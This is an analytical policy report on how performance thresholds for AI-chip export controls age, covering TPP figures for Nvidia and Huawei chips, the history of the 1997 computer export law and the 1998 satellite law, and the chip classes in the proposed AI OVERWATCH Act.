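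Two of the TPP figures are uncertain. According to specifications that Wccftech reproduced, Nvidia lists 4-bit speeds for Rubin of 50,000 trillion operations per second for running models and 35,000 trillion for training them. The table uses the lower speed, which gives the same TPP as Rubin's 8-bit speed. The higher speed would give a TPP of 200,000, so a statutory TPP limit would have to specify which advertised speeds count. The 910C figure is based on a reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk that 384 linked chips perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's total output imply nearly the same speed per chip. Epoch's database also lists an Ascend 920 with a TPP of about 14,400, but Huawei's roadmap lists no chip between the 910C and the 950.

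### The arithmetic of aging

A threshold's share of the frontier after t months is:

T ÷ (P × 2^(t/d))

T is the threshold, P is the TPP of today's best chip, and d is the number of months the best chip's performance takes to double. The threshold as a share of the best chip's performance halves every d months, whatever its starting value.

Estimates of d range from about 16 to 28 months. Epoch AI finds that performance at 16-bit precision has doubled every 2.3 years, or about 28 months. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* puts growth in raw machine learning performance at about 1.6 times a year since 2015, a doubling about every 18 months. The estimates probably differ because recent chips have gained speed at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, which a 16-bit measure misses. In the table above, TPP rose 28-fold from the A100 to Rubin in a little over six years, a doubling about every 16 months.

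BIS now reviews China sales case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000. That threshold starts at 15 percent of the frontier, measured against Rubin's TPP (P = 140,000). If the best chip's TPP doubles every 18 months (d = 18), it would reach 140,000 × 2^(12/18), or about 222,000, after 12 months, and the threshold would fall to 9.4 percent of the frontier.

| Months | d = 28 | d = 18 | d = 16 |
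|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 12 | 11.1% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| 24 | 8.3% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| 36 | 6.2% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

After three years, the limit would be about 6 percent of frontier performance under the slowest growth estimate and about 3 percent under the fastest. If Congress wanted to revisit the limit once it fell below a tenth of the frontier, it would need to do so after about 16 months in the first case and 9 in the second.

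The smooth curve is a rough guide at best. The 4,800 threshold that BIS set in October 2023 was 30 percent of the performance of the best chip at the time, the H100. With d = 18, the formula predicts that this share would fall to about 8 percent three years later. The actual share is 3.4 percent, which implies a doubling time of only 11 months. Much of the difference arises because the H100 was already a year old in October 2023, while Rubin had only just arrived in October 2026.

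The next few years could bring the opposite error. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra, the next version, to be anywhere from no faster than Rubin to twice as fast at 4 bits, and its densest racks have reportedly been delayed until 2028. A limit of 21,000 might therefore still be at 15 percent of the frontier in late 2027, then drop to a much lower percentage when the next generation ships. Drafters should expect the percentage to stay flat for long periods and then fall suddenly, and a review just before a launch would miss most of the change.

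### Ordinary chips reach the limit

As the most advanced chips improve, ordinary products improve too and eventually exceed limits that weren't written for them. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a card for professional workstations, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,000 × 4 = 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold and the A100's TPP. Restricting such products by mistake mostly harms trade, because sellers lose customers or wait for licenses, and BIS spends staff time on sales it would probably approve.

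Still, what counts as an ordinary chip is partly a matter of judgment. Epoch AI wouldn't be surprised if American AI labs were using this same card to help run their models. Old data center chips also stay useful for some time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. By that standard, the A100, now six years old, is too old for training frontier models, but a large cluster of them could still do a lot of work.

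### Designers build just under it

Once a threshold is published, chip designers can design to it. The most profitable legal chip comes as close as possible to the limit on whatever the rule restricts and is as good as possible at everything else. Nvidia's H20, for example, has 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but about 120 percent of its memory bandwidth.

Measured by TPP alone, the H20 was poor value. Epoch AI estimates that it gave buyers about a third as much computing power per dollar as an H100. Yet Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $18 billion of H20 sales from the start of 2024 through September 2025. Chinese customers bought it partly because they had few alternatives, but they were also paying for memory speed, which TPP did not measure.

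Chips can also keep improving while staying under a fixed limit. In 2028 a designer could combine a TPP of 2,399 with memory as fast as Rubin's, which has more than five times the H20's bandwidth, and the chip could still fall outside the thresholds in 3A090 if its die were large enough. BIS closed this route for the H20 with a letter. If Congress fixed a TPP threshold without addressing memory and left BIS no power to add other tests, the route would stay open until Congress acted again. The harm to security would grow each year as the features the threshold doesn't cover improved.

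### TPP stops tracking useful performance

A measure can lose its value even if designers don't exploit it, because people can start using chips differently. TPP is a decent guide to how fast a chip can train a model but, as the H20 showed, a poorer guide to how well it can run one. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and then produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time. The chip has to read the model's weights again for each one. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s can read them at most 40 times a second, however high its TPP. Operators partly get around this by serving many users with each reading, but Epoch AI finds that memory bandwidth is still frequently the bottleneck.

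A buyer who cares about memory bandwidth can rank chips differently from one who cares about computing power. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Lower-precision arithmetic causes a different problem, because a chip's TPP doesn't rise when it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. That was reasonable when AI developers needed the longer numbers. Many models now run well at 8 or even 4 bits, so a chip that can use the shorter numbers does far more useful work than its TPP indicates. Huawei's 950, for example, has a TPP about a third lower than the older 910C's. But the 910C doesn't natively support even 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, while the 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, about two and a half times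 the 910C's 16-bit speed. A TPP limit between 8,000 and 12,500 would cover the 910C but not the 950.

In *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's B300 running a large Chinese model at 4 bits delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 running it at 8 bits. By Epoch AI's TPP-based measure, the closely related GB300 offers only 2.3 times as much per dollar as an H100. The test covers one model and one kind of work, and it changes the hardware and the number format together, so it doesn't show that TPP is wrong by a factor of five in general. The drift caused by falling precision should also slow soon, because number formats have little room left to shrink.

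The largest gap may be that 3A090 applies to chips individually, while developers link them in groups. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes a test of AI coding agents, publicized by Nvidia, in which each GB300 in a 72-chip rack kept 57.5 agents working at once, against 1.4 for each H200. That is a 41-fold difference between chips whose TPPs differ less than fourfold. Nvidia chose which result to highlight, and the test suits big racks, but the broader trend is similar. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

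Huawei links large numbers of chips together to make up for their being weaker individually. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 Ascend 950s this year. Each system would have a combined TPP of about 66 million, more than six times that of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack. This comparison overstates the Huawei system's relative performance because any chip in Nvidia's rack can reach any other at full speed, whereas data crossing Huawei's system passes through shared links that can get congested, as Epoch AI explains. Still, a per-chip limit doesn't account for what a buyer can do with thousands of chips that each fall under it.

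Changes in how chips are used can also make a TPP limit too strict, for instance on a chip that is fast at 4-bit arithmetic but has slow memory. On balance, though, these changes have made old TPP limits looser than they look, which mostly harms security.

### China's own chips pass the limit

Once a country can make chips as good as the ones it isn't allowed to buy, the limit may no longer hold it back. By rated performance, China passed the 4,800 threshold years ago with Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Epoch AI dates to 2022 and which has a TPP of about 6,100. If Huawei keeps to its plan of doubling performance with each of the next two generations, its chips will match the H200's TPP in late 2027 and pass the ceiling of 21,000 in late 2028.

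But a chip's specifications don't show how many a country can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. High-speed memory is the bottleneck, and Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing against H200 exports, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

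Software widens the gap. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete the training even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Whether a limit still denies China anything should therefore be judged by whether China can make enough usable chips. Comparing data sheets will usually make the limit look obsolete too early.

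Once China has enough, the limit will harm trade without helping security. It may also harm security before then. Export controls push Chinese labs onto Huawei's Ascend chips, and the labs' complaints and fixes help Huawei improve its software. Epoch thinks this process could eventually improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but that it has barely begun. Raising a limit also doesn't guarantee that American firms will get the business back. Tom's Hardware reported in spring 2026 that Washington required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, but Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for overseas operations, and no H200s had shipped.

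### When a limit should stay where it is

Whether the falling share in the formula means that the threshold is decaying depends on the purpose of the limit. If the government wants to let China buy chips that are always, say, two generations old, the threshold has to rise with the frontier, and a fixed number soon becomes too strict. If it wants to hold a rival at a certain level while American companies move ahead, a fixed number does that.

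A fixed limit on chip sales to a rival leaves the rival further behind as chips improve. The ceiling of 21,000 is just above the TPP of AMD's MI300X, which came out in December 2023. A Chinese company that buys at the limit in late 2026 gets roughly the best chip available three years earlier. If the limit is unchanged in late 2029, the company will be buying six-year-old performance. People who want the United States to widen its lead should welcome that. The limit is therefore not wrong just because it is old, though the loopholes in what TPP measures still need attention.

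There is also a case for lowering a limit over time. A government may worry less about keeping its lead than about a specific capability, such as running surveillance systems across a whole country. A chip that could do that in 2023 can still do it in 2029, and better software will reduce the number of chips needed. In SemiAnalysis measurements cited by Epoch AI, the same 72-chip rack produced 1,920 tokens (words or word fragments) per second per chip with one software package and 9,228 with another. A limit based on what chips can do would therefore have to tighten as software improved, whereas one that tracked the frontier would have to loosen. Congress has to decide which of these it wants before it can choose sensibly between a fixed number and a moving one, and the official reasons for the controls support both.

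### Writing the limit in words

One reply is that the law could restrict chips without a number, either by function, such as "capable of training advanced AI models", or by end use, such as sales for military purposes. These terms don't go out of date when a faster chip appears, and a designer can't get around them by making a chip 1 percent slower.

The main drawback of a standard such as "capable of training advanced AI models" is that it is less clear than a fixed threshold. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet before signing a contract, and a customs officer can check the model number. Neither could tell from a data sheet whether a chip met the capability standard, because almost any data center chip can train advanced models if the buyer has enough of them, and what counts as advanced changes every few months. Since violators could face prison, cautious companies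 would probably refuse some legal sales, while bolder ones would argue that the standard didn't cover their chips.

A test of measured performance would be more precise than TPP. The law could limit how many AI agents a chip can run at a given speed, which is closer to what buyers want. But the result depends on the software as much as on the chip. A fivefold gain from a better software package would push some chips over the limit, including ones customers had already ordered, without any change to the hardware.

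End-use limits have a clear enough goal but are hard to check, because the chips have both civilian and military uses and the exporter has to rely on the buyer's word. Smugglers evade even the numerical limits. Epoch AI estimates that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025. If the government struggles to keep chips out of China, it will find it even harder to control what people there use them for.

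BIS already combines functional standards with numeric thresholds. Its November 2026 rule on remote access depends on a "significant volume" of computing, which BIS had to define as a number. That number, 12 million TPP, equals only 86 Rubin chips, little more than one rack, so it will become outdated as chips improve, like the other thresholds. A functional standard in a statute would probably end up with a number too, because exporters would ask BIS what the words meant and BIS would have to answer with one.

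## Earlier cases in which Congress wrote export thresholds and lists into law

In 1997 Congress set a performance threshold for computer exports, which the president could raise after a waiting period. In 1998 it moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods, and only another act of Congress could remove them. The first adjustment to the computer threshold took effect after a little over two years, while the satellite law stood for fourteen years.

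### American computers in weapons laboratories

The computer limit used composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, it was calculated from the machine's design, not measured in a test. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service study (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), traces the limit to 1992, when the Commerce Department required a license for computers above 195 MTOPS. The department raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

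In January 1996 the Clinton administration loosened the rules further and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a license for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, while civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without one. The exporter decided whether a buyer was military or civilian. The administration relied on a Stanford University study that concluded such machines had become impossible to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) later found that the study lacked evidence for this.

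Exporters' judgment soon proved unreliable. Russia reportedly acquired 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and a Sun Microsystems machine was found at a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), reports like these prompted Congress to act.

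The proposal came from an advocacy group, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which told a House subcommittee in April 1997 that exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country should require a license. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the House adopted the idea by a large margin and the Senate rejected it by a large margin. The computer industry, Vice President Gore, the national security adviser and the White House budget director opposed it. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on requiring notice instead, and President Clinton signed the requirement on 18 November 1997 as part of the defense act for fiscal year 1998.

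### What the 1997 act fixed

Section 1211 required anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country to notify the Commerce Department first. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The exporter had to apply for a license only if any of them objected in writing within ten days.

The president could set a new level, but it took effect only 180 days after he sent four congressional committees a report justifying it. The administration had asked for a wait of 30 to 60 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. Congress could stop the new level only by passing another law.

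Other parts of the act were harder to change. The president could remove a country from tier 3 after a 120-day wait, but could not remove China, Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan. Section 1213 required Commerce to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a tier 3 country, with no procedure for raising the threshold. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, pointed out that his staff would have to inspect such machines "in perpetuity" and predicted that the provision's "absurdity" would soon become obvious.

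The notice system caught questionable sales. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998), as BIS was then called, put it into effect on 3 February 1998. GAO's September report, *Export Controls* (1999), counted 938 notices by 19 March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales proceed and objected to 101, mostly because they suspected a link to military or weapons work. Of the resulting license applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those 79 sales. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received American computers without a license under the old rules. These results are fair evidence that government reviewers knew things about customers that exporters didn't. However, some of the 79 sales ended for ordinary commercial reasons, and some exporters switched to a machine below 2,000 MTOPS.

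The law was also burdensome. Reinsch had testified that the industry was selling about two such computers a week to these countries, but there were 938 notices in 58 weeks, or about 16 a week. Commerce completed 104 of the 390 inspections required for the first year. Nearly two thirds of the missing ones were in China, which had refused all such visits until June 1998. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, some of them for computers too old to be worth controlling.

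### How the limit moved

The table compares the tier 3 notice level over time with the speeds of computers from the same period. The dates come mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) and from McLoughlin and Fergusson. Most of the speeds are manufacturers' estimates that GAO collected in October 1999.

| Notice level (MTOPS) | In force from | Wait after report | Computers of the time (MTOPS) |
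|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | February 1998 | None (set in the act) | Single desktop processors, October 1999: 1,710 to 2,469 |
| 6,500 | January 2000 | 180 days | Four-processor server, October 1999: 4,584 |
| 12,500 | August 2000 | 180 days | Eight-processor server, forecast for mid-2000: 12,251 |
| 28,000 | 26 February 2001 | 180 days | Clusters of ordinary computers, 2000: up to 70,000 |
| 85,000 | 20 March 2001 | 60 days | As above |
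| 190,000 | March 2002 | About 60 days | One Itanium server chip: 6,500; a server with 32: nearly 190,000 |

Reinsch was right about the original number. By October 1999, less than two years after the act, single processors from AMD and Motorola exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so an exporter had to give ten days' notice before sending a desktop computer built around one of them to a Chinese office. But the statutory wait explains only part of the delay. The president could have sent Congress a report at any time, and he sent the first on 26 July 1999 (Federal Register 1999), 20 months after signing the act. The statutory wait then added 180 days.

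The act delayed only changes to the notice level, so the president could also raise the license threshold for civilian buyers immediately. He did so in July 1999, from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. In the autumn of 1999, a company selling a 10,000 MTOPS machine to a civilian customer in China therefore no longer needed a license but still had to give notice.

Congress later corrected the two most awkward features. In October 1999 it tied section 1213's inspection requirement to the adjustable notice level instead of a fixed 2,000 MTOPS. A year later, in the defense act for fiscal year 2001, it cut the wait from 180 days to 60. (McLoughlin and Fergusson give the old wait as 120 days, but that was the period for removing countries.) The 85,000 level replaced the 28,000 level after only 22 days, because the report for the 28,000 level was sent in August 2000 under the old wait and the report for the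 85,000 level was sent in January 2001 under the new one.

The limit then rose much faster than ordinary computers improved, whereas a fixed threshold falls relative to the frontier. It went from 2,000 MTOPS in January 2000 to 190,000 in March 2002, a 95-fold increase. Over roughly the same period, the speed of a single leading processor rose about threefold to fourfold, and in 2004 most new desktops still performed only 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The main reason was that officials changed the computer they compared the limit with, basing the 1999 civilian level on a server with eight processors and the 2002 level on one with 32.

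### Six reports, and six that GAO found wanting

GAO reviewed the president's justification for every increase from 1999 to 2006 and found all six justifications inadequate, but the increases still took effect.

The first report was supposed to assess how military use of the computers newly freed from export controls would affect US security, but it discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead. According to GAO's November 1999 *Export Controls* report, the administration called these computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. The Defense Department said that companies would produce servers with four and eight processors in the millions. But an industry study the department had used projected sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor servers and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor servers. The first report also cited German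 and Japanese manufacturers as foreign competition, although both countries had their own export controls.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found the next two justifications inadequate and called the whole system ineffective, because anyone could link uncontrolled computers into a cluster of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the license limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) faulted the increase to 85,000 MTOPS for reasons similar to those it gave for the first increase. The justification did not analyze military uses or how they would affect security.

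The increase to 190,000 MTOPS probably had the weakest justification. An industry group asked for it in a letter of August 2001, and company representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. When GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report, only Unisys was making one (*Export Controls*, 2002). Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply and told GAO that it lacked the resources. The lost business was also small, since in 2001 exporters filed 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved 15.

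The State Department replied that clusters made individual computers impossible to control, so the gaps in the report didn't matter much. This is the best argument for the increases, and GAO had made part of it two years earlier. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not truly equivalent to a single large machine, and countries of concern had found clusters hard to run. Government scientists had also judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. If they were right, a limit of 190,000 MTOPS loosened controls on many computers that would help those designers.

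By 2006 the executive branch had more or less stopped trying to meet the statutory test. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records the Defense Department's view that a full analysis of military uses was impractical. The department may well have been right, but GAO noted that the president's report neither acknowledged this nor indicated that the executive branch had asked Congress to change the requirement. GAO also found that 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 could now be exported to countries such as China and Russia without a license or conditions.

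Congress had received a detailed account of each failure, usually after the new level was already in force. The act gave Congress time and information to object to an increase, but the information was poor, and Congress never used the time to block one. It did keep the notice requirement. President Clinton recommended repealing the requirement in January 2001, but the House voted repeal down by 217 to 207 in May 2003.

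### Replacing the measure

The threshold was easier to change than the unit it was expressed in, MTOPS. The Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls in 1995, and in 2000 government and industry experts told GAO that the measure was invalid. Yet Commerce was still using it in 2002, when the Secretary of Commerce wrote to GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate the MTOPS control metric".

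The executive branch eventually replaced MTOPS without Congress amending the statute. An expert group took up the question in 2004, and in December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new formula. President Bush reported to Congress on 3 February 2006 that the new notice level would be 0.75 weighted teraflops, a unit that section 1211 doesn't mention. The rule took effect on 24 April. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought the change might need approval from Congress. Section 1211, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*, still gives the limit in MTOPS.

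The new measure, adjusted peak performance, works as follows:

Adjusted peak performance = rate of 64-bit calculations (trillions per second) × weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A vector machine reached 0.75 at 0.83 trillion calculations per second, while an ordinary cluster needed 2.5 trillion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula had rated cheap off-the-shelf systems equal to specialized machines with much greater military value. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which had become common in cheap processors, and counting them could overstate a system's scientific power by up to a factor of two.

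That choice made sense in 2006 but would suit AI chips badly, because they mostly compute with short numbers. If Congress had written the better formula into statute in 2006, the law would have had the wrong formula for the chips of 2022. BIS also considered measures that included memory speed or the speed of connections between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required confidential data from manufacturers. It has since been able to use one such measure, memory bandwidth, in its rule on H200-class chips.

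The reporting duty continued to slow changes long afterwards. The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the computer limit. BIS adopted many of their other changes in September 2010, but the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) explains that the computer limit had to wait for the president's report. Congress did not receive that report until 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. A later increase went faster. Members agreed on it in December 2015, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) dates the report to 1 June 2016 and the rule to September, almost 19 years after the 1997 act.

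### Satellites on the munitions list

Congress acted on satellites after a different scandal. In 1996 the Clinton administration finished moving commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's list of dual-use goods. Chinese rockets carrying satellites built by Hughes and Loral had failed in January 1995 and February 1996, and engineers from both companies helped investigate the failures. Critics feared that the engineers' advice would also make Chinese missiles more reliable, since rockets and missiles share much of their technology. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and its new owner Boeing paid $32 million.

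McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that the House set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox in 1998 to investigate the allegations. The committee didn't yet exist when Congress passed the 1997 computer law, although they present that law as partly a response to the Cox report. The satellite law also preceded the report, since President Clinton signed the defense act for fiscal year 1999 on 17 October 1998 and the committee published its findings in May 1999.

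Section 1513 of that act moved all satellites "and related items" from the Commerce list to the munitions list, with effect from 15 March 1999. The president normally decides what belongs on the munitions list, but this section removed that power for satellites. It contained no performance threshold, so a simple broadcasting satellite got the same treatment as an advanced one. It had no expiry date and no procedure for removing anything. It applied to exports to all countries, including close allies.

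Much of the harm came from the words "related items". Commerce's rules often did not cover foreign products with a small share of American parts. The munitions rules, called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), had no such exemption, so a European manufacturer that used a minor American component needed the State Department's permission to sell the finished satellite. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, began offering satellites without ITAR-controlled parts, which it advertised as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched some of them.

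Most estimates show the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing falling from well over half in the late 1990s to around half or less by the mid-2000s, but they vary a lot depending on whether they count orders, revenue or exports. In a survey that the Air Force and the Commerce Department published in 2007, space companies estimated that the munitions rules cost them several hundred million dollars a year in foreign sales, though these companies also wanted the law changed.

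It is hard to say how much of the fall the law caused. The telecommunications crash began soon after the law took effect and cut demand for satellites worldwide. European manufacturers had been improving for years, and some governments preferred to buy from domestic firms. Customers also order perhaps two dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can noticeably shift market shares. The "ITAR-free" satellites are better evidence of the law's effect than market share, because nobody would have designed a product to avoid American parts if the rules hadn't made those parts a burden. The law probably did cost American firms business, especially component suppliers, but it doesn't explain the whole decline.

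Together with older sanctions, which required a presidential waiver for each launch, the law ended the launching of American satellites on Chinese rockets. Its defenders counted this as a security benefit because it also ended the contacts between engineers that had caused the scandal. It is much less clear whether this held back China's missile program. Chinese rockets flew without a failure from October 1996 to August 2009, which could mean either that China no longer needed American help or that the help it had received was valuable.

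Satellite manufacturers pressed for years for a change, and the Obama administration later joined them. The House voted in 2009 to return the power to the president, but the Senate didn't take up the bill. Congress then asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks, and they concluded in April 2012 that most communications satellites could go back to Commerce's list without harming national security. The defense act for fiscal year 2013, signed on 2 January 2013, restored the president's power to move them. It kept a ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, which the president could waive case by case after notifying Congress. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's control on 10 November 2014, 15 years and 8 months after they had left it.

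### What happens when Congress does nothing

The computer act suggests that a number is no safer in a statute than a list. Its inspection requirement was a number with no adjustment procedure, and Congress had to pass a second act to fix it. Congress did so within two years, so statutory correction isn't always slow. The correction for satellites took much longer, even though the House had voted for a change and the Defense Department came to support one.

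The more important difference was that if Congress did nothing, the president's new level for computers took effect, while the old restriction on satellites stayed in place. Congress was inactive most of the time in both cases, so the computer limit loosened over time, and the satellite rule stayed strict even after the government's own experts thought it unnecessary for most satellites. An adjustment clause therefore determines whether controls are more likely to end up too loose or too strict. A clause like section 1211 mostly protects exporters from an outdated limit, and it does little for security if the president can satisfy it with a weak report. A drafter more worried about security could require Congress to approve an increase, or make the increase depend on an independent finding about foreign supply.

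AI chips differ from both products in ways that affect this choice, beginning with supply. American companies and their partners dominated the market for fast computers in 1999 too, but those machines used ordinary processors that manufacturers sold by the million with few export restrictions, so the claim that nobody could control them was plausible, though sometimes exaggerated. A few companies design advanced AI chips, TSMC makes most of them, and Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. An administration today would have a weaker case for raising a chip threshold on the grounds that the product was "uncontrollable", at least until Chinese production grows or smuggling gets much worse.

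The satellite case is also weaker evidence about lost chip markets than industry groups might like. A customer in 2003 could buy a comparable satellite from a European company, while a Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia has no equally good supplier with enough chips to sell. The satellite law also restricted sales to the whole world, whereas the current chip bills are aimed mainly at China and other adversaries. When Congress loosened the satellite rules for everyone else in 2013, it left the ban on China in place.

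The computer limit required exporters to give notice of a sale but did not ban it. Agencies let 88 percent of the notified sales go ahead, most within ten days, so the outdated limit delayed sales more than it prevented them. If the act had instead barred licenses for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, it would have shut some ordinary desktop computers out of the Chinese market by the autumn of 1999, and the 180-day wait would have kept them out until January.

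## What the AI OVERWATCH Act writes into statute

Unlike the 1997 computer law, which slowed sales without forbidding any, the AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid some. BIS could not license the sale of AI chips above a set performance level to Chinese buyers. It could license sales of chips below that level, but only after notifying Congress.

Two of the act's several versions set out the mechanism in full, with identical thresholds and identical rules for changing them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), or S. 4456, on 30 April with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the House defense bill in June. Negotiators changed at least some of the April text in a later version, which they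 put into the defense bill published on 8 December 2026. As of 9 December, neither chamber had passed that bill, so none of these limits was law.

### Two classes of chip

The April and June texts add a section to ECRA that applies to sales to any company located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State may add others, but only from BIS's list of embargoed countries as it stood on 1 January 2026. Under the parent-company test, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would need a license whatever BIS announced, which would end the kind of doubt that arose in 2025 when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

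A "covered" chip needs a license. A "restricted" chip is a covered chip that BIS must refuse to license to these buyers. A chip belongs to a class if it meets the criteria in any one row of the table.

| Class | TPP | Performance density | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 4,800 or more | any | any |
| Covered | 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more | any |
| Covered | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more | any |
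| Covered | any | any | Memory 1,400 or more, interconnect 1,100 or more, or 1,700 or more combined |
| Restricted | 21,000 or more | any | any |
| Restricted | 1,600 or more | 21 or more | any |
| Restricted if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | any | any |
| Restricted if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more | any |
| Restricted if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more | any |

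The first three rows together cover the same range of TPP and density as the four rows of 3A090. If that range were set in statute, BIS could no longer release a chip from controls by raising the thresholds in its own list.

The bandwidth row goes beyond 3A090. It resembles the limit that BIS imposed on Nvidia's H20 by letter in April 2025, and it would cover the H20. With a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, the chip does not trigger any of the three computing tests, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the threshold.

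The upper limits follow BIS's January 2026 rule on H200-class chips. The TPP limit of 21,000 is the same as the rule's, and the density limit of 21 is just above the H200's 19.4. As in 3A090, the density test stops a company from splitting a restricted chip into smaller ones that BIS could license.

On these numbers, Nvidia's H20 and H200 and AMD's MI325X are covered, and BIS could license them. Nvidia's B200, B300 and Rubin are restricted. Both classes exclude central processing units and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so BIS alone would still decide how to control exports of a fast gaming card.

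The covered class also includes any product classified under 3A090 or 4A090 (the matching entry for computers that contain such chips), and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those products. That last phrase would help BIS deal with a chip designed to fall just under every numerical threshold, but it brings back some of the vagueness that numbers are supposed to remove. An exporter with a chip slightly below the thresholds would have to ask BIS whether it was similar enough to count.

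### Two equal chips, one old and one new

The last three rows of the table use the same computing thresholds that define the covered class, so the Act bars BIS from licensing nearly every chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that would otherwise need a license.

Suppose a company makes two data center chips, each with a TPP of 15,000 and a die of 800 square millimeters, for a density of 18.75. It began marketing one in November 2025 and the other in March 2026. The older chip is covered because its TPP is above 4,800, but it is below both upper limits, so BIS may license it to a Chinese company. The newer chip is restricted, so BIS must refuse a license, even though the two chips could be equally useful to the Chinese army.

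Slowing the newer chip slightly wouldn't help. At a TPP of 4,700, its density would be about 5.9, far above the 1.6 threshold that applies at that speed. On the same die, the maker would have to cut the TPP below 2,400, which gives a density just under 3.0, and the chip would lose 84 percent of its computing power. BIS could still license an older chip with a TPP of 20,900.

The cutoff date looks arbitrary as a way to deny China a given level of performance. It makes more sense as a response to the A800, the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market around earlier thresholds. It limits the chips China can buy to products that already existed, so nobody gains by designing a new one just under 21,000. The January rule has a similar condition for case-by-case review. The cutoff had also passed by the time Banks introduced S. 4456, so no company could rush a product to market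 to qualify.

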